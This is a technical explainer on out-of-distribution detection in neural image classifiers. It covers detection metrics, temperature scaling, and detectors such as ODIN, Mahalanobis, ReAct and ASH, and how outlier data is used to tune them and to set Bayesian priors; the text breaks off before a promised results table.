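# Out-of-distribution data as a tuning signal for uncertainty in neural networks, and the Outlier Exposure method

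## Out-of-distribution data and how a network's uncertainty is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It learns the classes from labeled examples and can only answer from its list. If a classifier of animals is given a photograph of a car, it will name an animal, possibly with a high probability. Out-of-distribution detection aims to identify such inputs before anyone relies on the answer. Most detectors use the network's output or its internal activity to score how familiar the input looks, then set aside inputs that score below a threshold.

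A detector's settings can be tuned by testing it on examples that the developer knows are out-of-distribution. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, chose the settings of their detector, ODIN, this way. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained the network itself on out-of-distribution examples so that it learned to be unsure about them. Both methods assume, perhaps wrongly, that these examples resemble the ones that will turn up later in some useful respect.

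### Logits, softmax and misplaced confidence

For every input a classifier computes one raw number per class, which researchers call a logit. A higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 3, 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the first logit to 5 increases the probability of its class to about 94%. The class probabilities always add up to 100%, so none is left for "none of these".

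Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed much of this overconfidence to the exponential in the softmax formula. A small increase in one logit can change the probabilities substantially, and the network rarely gives all classes equal probability, even for inputs where that would be the sensible output. When they fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

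*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common family of networks can assign probabilities arbitrarily close to 100% to a class for inputs far from the training data. These networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions and computes a linear function (plus a constant) inside each. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from there every logit changes at a constant rate. Under a mild condition on the network, one class has a higher rate than all the others for almost every starting input. Its lead then grows without limit, and its probability approaches 100%.

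The theorem applies only when inputs can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum. It also does not hold for every kind of classifier. Hein and colleagues showed that networks of radial basis functions, whose units respond only near stored points, assign all classes almost equal probability far from the training data.

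In practice, users can't tell a wrong answer from a right one if the network gives both with 91% confidence. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model for certain skin lesions that is given an image of a different skin condition in the clinic, or an image with no lesion. If the system detected such an image, it could pass the case to a doctor, much as a self-driving car could fall back on its other sensors.

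### In-distribution data, near outliers and far outliers

In-distribution (ID) data comes from the same source as the network's training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or outliers, comes from any other source. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, which describes a benchmark for comparing detectors. They count a distribution as OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has practically none. Pictures of cars are OOD for a dataset of animals by this definition, because a car with the label "car" never occurs there.

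Whether harder cases count as ID depends on what "the same source" means. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID because the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes. They call a change in the images' appearance covariate shift and a change in the classes semantic shift. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) use a narrower definition of ID that excludes even an unseen viewpoint of a familiar object. Most experiments follow the class-based definition, using one whole dataset as ID and other datasets with no classes in common as the outliers. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are closely related tasks. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that researchers often use the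 names interchangeably, though the testing protocols differ.

Near outliers closely resemble the training data, and far outliers do not. The standard example is CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Its near outliers include images from CIFAR-100, which has the same style but a hundred other classes. Its far outliers include house numbers, handwritten digits and surface textures. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, described the difference using the two kinds of shift: near outliers differ from ID data only in their classes, while far outliers also have an obviously different style.

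That rule breaks down for ImageNet, whose thousand classes are so varied that almost any image resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the ImageNet outliers into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses that split. This means that near outliers on ImageNet are harder to detect by definition. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) considers even harder "adjacent" outliers, which share most of their visual features with the ID images, such as the same face with a different expression.

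### The maximum softmax probability detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that a network's confidence can be misleading as an absolute number but still useful for comparing inputs. Outliers tend to get a lower top probability than correctly classified in-distribution examples. For example, if real digits usually get 99%, an input that gets 91% may be an outlier.

Their detector uses only this observation. It runs the input through the network, takes the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and flags the input as an outlier if the MSP falls below a threshold. The detector is post-hoc, meaning that it works on an already trained network without changing its weights, and it needs no outliers for training. It has been the baseline for newer methods ever since.

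### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

Raising the threshold catches more outliers but also flags more ordinary inputs. To see how the usual metrics account for this trade-off, suppose four ID images receive confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four outliers receive 0.97, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random ID example gets a higher confidence than a random outlier. In this example, there are 16 pairs of an ID image and an outlier. The ID image at 0.99 has higher confidence than all four outliers, those at 0.95 and 0.90 have higher confidence than three each, and the one at 0.60 has higher confidence than two. That is 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing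 gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

Some papers treat the outliers as the positive class, meaning the class to detect, and others treat the ID data as the positive class. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC is the same either way, provided one also flips the sign of the score. AUROC also does not depend on how common outliers are.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on both. With outliers as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. If we go through the eight images from least to most confident, the precision at each successive outlier is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/7. Their average, a standard estimate of the area, is 83%. With the ID images as the positive class, the same calculation gives 77%.

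Replacing every ID image with five copies gives one outlier for every five ID images, the ratio that Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used in their tests. The detector has not changed and AUROC stays at 75%, but AUPR with outliers as the positive class drops from 83% to 65%. The AUPR for pure guessing equals the share of positives, so it also drops, from 50% to about 17%. An AUPR figure therefore means little without the ratio of outliers to ID images. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, guessing scores an AUPR of about 0.67 on the raw recordings and about 0.5 once the two groups are balanced.

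FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class. It is the share of the other class that the detector wrongly labels positive, so what it measures depends on which class is treated as positive. The example below has only four images per group, so it uses 100% instead of 95%.

| | ID data as positive class | Outliers as positive class |
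|---|---|---|
| The threshold lets the detector | accept 95% of ID examples | catch 95% of outliers |
| FPR95 is the share of | outliers that slip through | ID examples that raise a false alarm |
| Value for the eight images | 50% | 75% |
| Convention of | Liang and colleagues (ODIN) | Hendrycks and colleagues (Outlier Exposure) |

To accept every ID image, the detector must accept any score of 0.60 or above, which lets in the outliers at 0.97 and 0.70. To catch every outlier, it must flag every score up to 0.97, including those of three of the four ID images. The same detector with the same scores therefore has an error rate of 50% or 75%, depending on which requirement it must meet. For this reason, FPR95 figures from the ODIN paper and the Outlier Exposure paper shouldn't be compared directly.

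Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found this mismatch across the literature, including papers that never state which class they treat as positive. Recent papers still differ, as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID data as positive, while *MorphSNN* (2026) treats the outliers as positive.

The two conventions also require different data. A developer can find the threshold that accepts 95% of ID examples from ID data alone, but finding the threshold that catches 95% of outliers requires outliers, and the result changes with the outlier dataset. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to thresholds that vary by dataset, since a detector in real use has a single threshold for all the inputs it receives. They see a related problem with AUROC, because a perfect score guarantees only that some threshold separates ID examples from outliers, and the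 gap between the two groups' scores may be very narrow.

### Calibration and temperature

Detection is the ability to give ID examples and outliers different scores, while calibration is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which a calibrated network should get 80 right. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the average confidence of a small, older network closely matched its accuracy, while a much deeper network was more accurate but far too confident.

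Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

At $T = 2$, the logits 5, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 74% instead of 94%. A very high temperature makes the probabilities nearly equal, and one near zero gives the top class almost all of the probability. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the classes, so the network's accuracy stays the same. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that raising a classifier's temperature increases its uncertainty, measured as entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the classes), unless the probabilities are already equal. They also proved that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits guaranteed to leave every prediction unchanged.

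Guo and colleagues choose the $T$ that gives the correct labels of held-out examples the highest probability overall. They assume that these examples come from the same distribution as the training and test data. This temperature corrects the network's confidence on familiar inputs, but it is not guaranteed to do so on out-of-distribution inputs. Under the conditions of the ReLU theorem, no fixed temperature can help, because the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit even after division by $T$.

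Temperature can still affect an MSP detector. It never changes the order of the classes for a single input, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Suppose one input has logits 3, 1 and 1, and another has 3, 2 and −10. At $T = 1$ the first has the higher top probability, 79% against 73%. At $T = 10$ the second does, 46% against 38%. Whether this swap improves detection depends on which input is the outlier, and a calibration set of ID examples is not enough to determine that.

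### The three roles of outliers

Known outliers can be used in three ways in an experiment, and most disputes about the results concern whether those uses are kept separate.

Auxiliary outliers are data used to train the network, as in Outlier Exposure, so they change its weights. An OOD tuning set helps to choose hyperparameters without updating the network's weights. Hyperparameters are settings that ordinary training does not learn, such as a temperature, a threshold or the weight of one term in the training loss. Test outliers are used only to evaluate the finished detector. A single project can need all three. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, for example, trained on one large collection of outliers, chose the weight of their extra loss term using a few others, and reported results on datasets they had used for neither purpose.

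The line between training and tuning is not sharp. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, describe how researchers currently tune post-hoc detectors. Some use outliers to choose a single constant. Others fit one weight per network layer or train a small model that combines several detection scores. None of these methods changes the original network, but a detector with thousands of parameters can learn the peculiarities of the outliers it is tuned on, much as a network would during training.

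Test outliers have to be kept separate from the data used to develop a detector, more strictly than ordinary test data, for a reason that Shafaei and colleagues explain. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. That assumption has no basis for outliers, since those encountered in use may look nothing like those in the laboratory. A detector can learn to distinguish its ID data from one set of outliers very well and then miss the next set. Testing it on the same kind of outlier used to develop it will not reveal this weakness.

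Leakage occurs when information about the test outliers reaches the method through its training or tuning data. It can happen without retraining, for example when researchers choose $T$ on a few hundred images from a dataset and then report results on the rest of that dataset.

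## Choosing the settings of a detector on held-out outliers

A post-hoc detector doesn't change the network's weights, but most detectors have settings that the developer must choose. This requires inputs that the detector should reject as well as ID examples, because a detector that gives every input the same high score accepts all ID examples but catches no outliers. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that nearly all modern detectors depend critically on such settings. Benchmarks typically assume that the developer has a held-out set of outliers for choosing them.

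### The tuning loop

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Train the classifier on ID data and freeze its weights.
2. List candidate settings, such as ten temperatures.
3. For each candidate, run the detector on held-out ID examples and on the OOD tuning set, and record the scores.
4. Measure how well the scores separate the two groups, for example by FPR95 or AUROC, and keep the best candidate.
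5. With that candidate in place, set the threshold, usually so that the detector accepts 95% of ID examples.
6. Test the finished detector on ID examples and outliers that played no part in the earlier steps.

The loop takes little compute because it doesn't involve retraining the network. To try another temperature, the developer only has to recompute a softmax from existing logits. Setting the threshold in step 5 requires only ID data, so the outliers influence the detector only through the comparison in steps 3 and 4. That comparison finds the best candidate for one tuning set, and a different candidate may do better on another set of outliers.

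### ODIN's two settings

ODIN, a detector by Liang and colleagues, adds two operations to the MSP detector, one of which is the temperature scaling that Guo and colleagues used for calibration. The score of an image $x$ is its highest temperature-scaled probability, $S(x;T) = \max_k p_k$.

The other operation changes the image slightly before the network scores it:

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

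The gradient $\nabla_x \log S$ gives the direction and rate at which the log of the score changes with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the direction. Since the two minus signs cancel, the formula moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. Liang and colleagues adapted this from adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters slightly to make a classifier fail. The attacker lowers the score of the correct class, whereas ODIN raises the score of the class the network already predicts, so it needs no label.

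ODIN then computes $S(\tilde{x};T)$ and flags the image as an outlier if the score does not exceed the threshold. The classifier can still use the original version of each accepted image, so ID accuracy does not change. ODIN requires one backward pass and a second forward pass for every image.

Liang and colleagues chose $T$ from ten values between 1 and 1,000, and $\varepsilon$ from 21 evenly spaced values between 0 and 0.004, for a total of 210 combinations. For each outlier dataset, they set aside 1,000 random images for tuning, kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 (with ID data as the positive class), and tested it on the dataset's remaining images. The settings could therefore differ between outlier datasets.

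ODIN's best-known result comes from a DenseNet, a type of deep image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. The outliers were patches cropped from TinyImageNet, a collection of small images from 200 ImageNet classes. The MSP detector misclassified 34.7% of them as in-distribution, while ODIN misclassified 4.3%. AUROC rose from 95.3% with MSP to 99.1% with ODIN.

ODIN set the record in 2017, but the improvement varied widely with the network and the outliers. On the same pair of datasets, it reduced the error of a Wide ResNet, another common architecture, only from 38.9% to 23.4%. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the error fell from 82.2% to 44.3% when the outliers were whole TinyImageNet images shrunk to size. Near outliers were much harder to detect. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the error fell from 57.1% to 47.2%, and with the two datasets swapped it barely fell (81.8%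 to 81.4%).

The best temperature was almost always 1,000, the highest value searched, including for every dataset of natural images from a different source than the training data. The best perturbation size varied more. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.0014 on most outlier datasets but 0 on cropped scene photographs from the LSUN collection, where any perturbation made detection worse. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best size for those same scenes was 0.0038.

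Liang and colleagues also varied the number of tuning images from 200 to 2,000 and tested the resulting settings on 8,000 other outliers. FPR95 tended to stabilize once the tuning set exceeded about 1,000 images. This is plausible for a detector with two settings, since the images are only used to rank 210 candidates. The experiment measures how many images of one kind the search needs, but it provides little evidence about how many kinds it needs. Liang and colleagues did, however, find mostly similar error rates after tuning on one dataset and testing on another.

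### Why a high temperature helps

A detector needs only the ranking of the inputs, which the temperature can change. A temperature of 1,000 can therefore help detection, even though with ten classes it pushes nearly every probability to about 10% and makes the output useless as a calibrated confidence.

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives image A the logits (10, 7, 0) and image B the logits (5, 1, 1).

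| Temperature | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 0.813 | 0.787 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.427 |
| 1,000 | 0.3348 | 0.3342 |

At $T = 1$ the network looks more confident about B, because the softmax at this temperature depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits. That gap is 3 for A and 4 for B. A's third logit is 10 below its largest, but this hardly matters because $e^{-10}$ is close to zero.

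At a high temperature all the gaps count. Write $\Delta_i$ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of another class $i$. When $T$ is large, each term $e^{-\Delta_i/T}$ in the softmax is close to $1 - \Delta_i/T + \Delta_i^2/2T^2$, so for $N$ classes

$$S \approx \frac{1}{N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \Delta_i + \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$$

As $T$ grows, the term with squared gaps shrinks much faster than the term with plain gaps, so for large $T$ the score ranks inputs by the mean gap between the top logit and the others. The mean gap is (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5 for A and (4 + 4)/2 = 4 for B, so A scores higher.

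Measurements by Liang and colleagues explain why this order usually helps detection. On their networks, ID images tended to have a larger mean gap than outliers. Among images with the same mean gap, ID images also tended to have larger squared gaps because their other logits were more spread out. In their example, a network given a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog produces an output for "cat" close to the one for "dog", since the two classes look alike, and much lower outputs for "car" and "truck". An outlier from TinyImageNet produced one high logit and a fairly flat set of others. Image A resembles the dog and image B the outlier. At low temperatures, the larger squared gaps lower the dog's score, and a high temperature removes this effect.

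The same formula explains why raising $T$ stops helping once the mean gap determines the ranking, since the ranking then no longer changes. Liang and colleagues proved that the detection error without perturbation approaches a constant as $T$ grows, and in their experiments it barely changed above about $T = 100$.

The perturbation helps for a separate reason. To a first approximation, it raises the log of the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This sum tended to be larger for ID images than for outliers with the same score, so the perturbation raises the scores of ID images more and widens the gap. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse. ODIN needs outliers for tuning because both regularities are observations about particular networks and outliers, not consequences of the mathematics of the softmax.

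### The Mahalanobis detector

ODIN works with the logits, while Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the network's features. Features, also called activations, are the numbers that a layer passes to the next one. The final layer combines the features from the penultimate layer into logits.

Their detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. It first computes the average feature vector $\hat{\mu}_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\hat{\Sigma}$, shared by all classes, which describes how the features vary around those averages. The score of an input with features $f(x)$ is

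$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x) - \hat{\mu}_c\big)^\top \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} \big(f(x) - \hat{\mu}_c\big)$$

This is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. Unlike ordinary distance, Mahalanobis distance accounts for the spread of the data. If the training features typically vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 unit in another, a deviation of 5 units is unremarkable in the first direction but very unusual in the second.

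The score models each class's features as a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues justified this by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, so the features of a softmax classifier might also be Gaussian. This makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) later ran a statistical test on such features and found that they were not normally distributed.

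The detector described so far needs no outliers, but Lee and colleagues added two components that do. First, like ODIN, the detector perturbs the image to raise its score, with a perturbation size chosen from 11 values. Second, it computes a score $M_\ell$ at the end of each block of layers and takes the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$. A logistic regression, a simple model that learns to tell two groups apart, finds the weights $\alpha_\ell$ from labeled ID examples and outliers. Layers that do not help to separate the two groups get a weight near zero. For each pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues tuned both components on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers.

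Lee and colleagues measured how much each component contributed, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as outliers. The figures are the share of outliers that each version caught while accepting 95% of in-distribution images.

| Detector | Outliers caught |
|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 54.5% |
| With perturbation | 92.3% |
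| With layer weights | 91.5% |
| With both | 96.4% |

The distance alone beat MSP but did much worse than ODIN. The detector beat ODIN only when it included components tuned on images of house numbers, the same kind of image used in the test.

Lee and colleagues also tuned the detector on adversarial examples, for developers who have no outliers. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the share of TinyImageNet images caught fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. But for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the share of house numbers caught fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. Their conclusion that the detector maintains its performance without outliers for tuning holds for some of their dataset pairs, but not for CIFAR-100 and house numbers with this ResNet.

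The detector's strong 2018 results did not hold on larger problems. In a comparison on ImageNet, it missed 87.4% of outliers, while the much simpler MSP detector missed 67.0%. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), who ran the comparison in *ReAct*, suggested that the Gaussian estimates become less workable with a thousand classes.

### Detectors with one setting

Many later detectors also use the features but have fewer settings. Sun, Guo and Li based their detector, ReAct, on the observation that outliers often produce a few unusually high activations in the penultimate layer, which inflate the logits. ReAct caps every activation in that layer at a limit $c$ before the final layer computes the logits. By default, it then scores the input with the energy score, $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which has no settings of its own and is high when at least one logit is high.

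The only setting is the limit $c$, which ReAct expresses as a percentile $p$ of the activations on ID data. If $p$ is 90, 90% of ID activations lie below $c$. Sun, Guo and Li tried seven percentiles and chose 90, using a tuning set that contained only images of random Gaussian noise. They had first checked that noise produces a similar pattern of high activations. On ImageNet, clipping at this percentile reduced the average FPR95 over four outlier datasets from 58.4% to 31.4%. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by about one percentage point, which a developer can avoid by classifying accepted images with the unclipped activations.

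ASH, short for activation shaping, does nearly the opposite and removes low activations. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) describes three variants, all of which set the lowest $p$ percent of an input's activations to zero. ASH-P leaves the remaining activations unchanged, ASH-B replaces them all with one constant, and ASH-S multiplies them by $e^{s_1/s_2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sums of the activations before and after the removal. If the remaining activations make up half of the original sum, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. ASH computes the cutoff separately for each input, so it needs no statistics from the training data.

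ReAct and ASH were tested on the same type of network and the same four outlier datasets, so their published figures show how much the percentile matters. The table gives the average FPR95 on ImageNet.

| $p$ | ReAct (clips above $p$) | ASH-S (removes below $p$) | ASH-B (removes below $p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 41.5% | 26.6% | 24.0% |
| 85 | 34.1% | 24.3% | 25.3% |
| 90 | 31.4% | 22.8% | 27.6% |
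| 95 | 35.4% | 26.0% | 32.6% |
| 99 | 44.6% | 40.5% | 45.4% |

At its best setting, ASH-S beats ReAct by almost nine percentage points, but at $p = 99$ it does worse than a well-tuned ReAct. Comparisons between detectors therefore partly reflect how well each was tuned. The best $p$ also varies by dataset and variant. Djurisic and colleagues used 90 on ImageNet and 95 on CIFAR-10 for ASH-S, and 65 on ImageNet and 95 on CIFAR-10 for ASH-B.

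Raising the percentile $p$ in ASH-S removes more activations and also increases the factor that multiplies the rest. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023) separated the two effects and found that removal alone steadily lowers AUROC as $p$ rises. Djurisic and colleagues had reported a modest gain from removal alone at $p = 60$, but ASH-S did much better in their experiments too, so most of the benefit seems to come from the scaling.

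Besides $p$, the settings of ASH include the variant and the layer where it is applied. When Djurisic and colleagues applied ASH-S with $p = 90$ in the third of the network's four blocks instead of after the penultimate layer, FPR95 rose from 22.8% to 98.5%.

The nearest-neighbor detector (KNN) of Sun and colleagues uses the training examples in place of the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian distributions. It rescales each feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from a new input to its $k$-th nearest training example. A large distance suggests an outlier. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, its average FPR95 was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis detector.

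The detector has one setting, $k$, which Sun and colleagues chose from ten values between 1 and 5,000. They settled on 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. They call the detector "OOD-agnostic" because its threshold depends only on ID data, but they chose $k$ with the validation procedure from the Outlier Exposure paper, which uses outliers.

### Detectors with three and seven settings

ReAct changes only high activations and ASH removes only low ones. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023) asked in *VRA* what the best possible change would be. They looked for a function $g$ that replaces each activation $z$ with $g(z)$, raises the average activation of ID data relative to that of outliers, and alters ID activations as little as possible. The function should minimize

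$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[(g(z) - z)^2\big] - 2\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[g(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[g(z)]\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}$ are averages over ID data and outliers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims. For each value of $z$ this is a simple quadratic in $g(z)$. At its minimum, the best function $g^*$ changes the activation by

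$$g^*(z) - z = \lambda\,\frac{p_{\text{in}}(z) - p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)}$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}(z)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(z)$ measure how common the value $z$ is in ID data and in outliers. The best function raises activations that are more common in ID data and lowers those that are more common in outliers. When Xu and colleagues estimated both distributions for ImageNet and several outlier datasets, the resulting function suppressed very low and very high activations and amplified those in between.

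Detectors of this kind need tuning because the ideal function given by the formula depends on $p_{\text{out}}$, the distribution of the outliers, which the developer doesn't know. Xu and colleagues achieved near-perfect detection with complete knowledge of the test outliers. Without that knowledge, the practical detector has to approximate the function with a few adjustable numbers.

VRA sets activations below one threshold to zero and clips those above another. The extended version, VRA+, also adds a constant to everything in between. Its three settings are the two percentiles of the ID activations used as thresholds and the size of the constant. Xu and colleagues tried 4, 5 and 6 values for these, or 120 combinations, and tuned on Gaussian noise images, as in ReAct. On the four ImageNet outlier datasets, VRA+ averaged an FPR95 of 23.3%, about the same as ASH and lower than ReAct's 31.4%.

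*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes this further with PLF, a function made of three straight segments. Its seven settings are the two points where the segments meet, two slopes and three heights. The paper derives the best function for each of three theoretical distributions of outlier features and finds that PLF can approximate all three functions. A developer can therefore choose the settings on the tuning set without deciding in advance which distribution the outliers follow.

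With seven settings, trying every combination is impractical, because ten values for each would make ten million candidates. Mondal and colleagues tuned PLF with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next candidate. Having more settings also makes it easier to fit the peculiarities of a single tuning set. Mondal and colleagues give this as the reason VRA and PLF often performed poorly after tuning on artificial outliers such as noise.

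## Setting the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks with outliers

Post-hoc detectors such as ODIN and ReAct use a single fixed set of network weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network describes its weights with a probability distribution. To classify an image, the Bayesian network averages the predictions of many plausible sets of weights. These sets all fit the training data, so their predictions should be similar on familiar images. On unfamiliar images the predictions may differ, which lowers the confidence of the average. The spread of the plausible weights depends on a setting called the prior precision, which some researchers choose using outliers.

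### The Laplace approximation and the prior precision

Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the weights $\theta$ after training on data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

The likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct training labels. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive, and is usually a Gaussian centered at zero. Its precision $\tau$ is one divided by its variance, so a low precision lets the weights range widely. Combining the likelihood and the prior gives the posterior $p(\theta \mid D)$.

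Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a modern network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centered on $\theta^*$, the weights that ordinary training found. Its covariance is

$$\Sigma = (H + \tau I)^{-1}$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the training loss at $\theta^*$, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A developer can compute this for an already trained network, and often does so only for the last layer.

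Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 0.01 in another. With $\tau = 1$, the variances in these directions are about 0.001 and 0.99. With $\tau = 0.1$, they are about 0.001 and 9.1. The training data determine the first variance, while the second depends almost entirely on the prior.

For a classifier with two classes, a standard approximation of the averaged prediction is

$$p \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

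Here $m$ is the logit at the trained weights and $v$ is the variance of the logit under the Gaussian. The square root works like a temperature that varies with the input.

This matters because ReLU networks are overconfident far from the training data, and no fixed temperature can correct that. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian over the weights limits this overconfidence in two-class networks. As an input moves away from the data, $m$ grows in proportion to the distance, but so does the square root of $v$, so their ratio levels off and the confidence approaches a limit below 100%. A Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough. But the limit depends on the width of the Gaussian, so the theorem does not guarantee low confidence. Lowering $\tau$ reduces the confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar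 inputs.

### Why in-distribution data says little about the prior

An ordinary network would give 98.2% confidence to both an ID image and an outlier if each had $m = 4$. The table shows what happens when a wider Gaussian increases both variances tenfold.

| Input | $v$ before | Confidence before | $v$ after | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 0.1 | 0.981 | 1 | 0.967 |
| Outlier | 10 | 0.858 | 100 | 0.653 |

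The network's confidence drops by about 20 percentage points on the outlier and by little more than one on the ID image. A validation set of ID images shows only the smaller drop. If the network classifies the ID image correctly, this drop even makes the wider Gaussian look slightly worse, because the correct label becomes less probable. Misclassified images favor the wider Gaussian, but they too only provide information about inputs near the training data.

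The example probably exaggerates the effect on the ID image. That image's logit depends mostly on directions in which the training data fix the weights, so changing $\tau$ may barely affect the logit's variance. The outlier therefore provides most of the information about the right value of $\tau$.

More in-distribution data would not solve this problem. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a task with two input features in which the label depends only on the sign of the first. A new input has an ordinary first value, but its second is 1,000, far outside the training range. The network should take this value into account if the second feature is a medical measurement, but can rightly ignore it if the feature is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data could be identical in both cases.

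### Tuning the prior on random noise

In *Being Bayesian*, Kristiadi and colleagues considered the usual method, which chooses the prior that makes the correct labels of held-out ID data most probable. They judged it inadequate because it considers only points close to the training data, and added a term for outliers:

$$\min_\tau \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\log p(t_i \mid x_i) + \lambda\, \mathrm{entropy}\big[p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i)\big]\Big)$$

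The first term rewards confidence in the correct label $t_i$ of each ID image $x_i$. The second rewards uncertainty, measured as entropy, on each outlier $\tilde{x}_i$. Kristiadi and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to 0.25. In the example above, the wider Gaussian worsens the first term by about 0.014 on the ID image. It also raises the outlier's entropy by 0.24, which improves the weighted second term by 0.06, so the wider Gaussian scores better on this objective.

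Their OOD tuning set consisted only of uniform noise images, and they used it only to choose the prior variance. The table shows results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with a Laplace approximation of the last layer.

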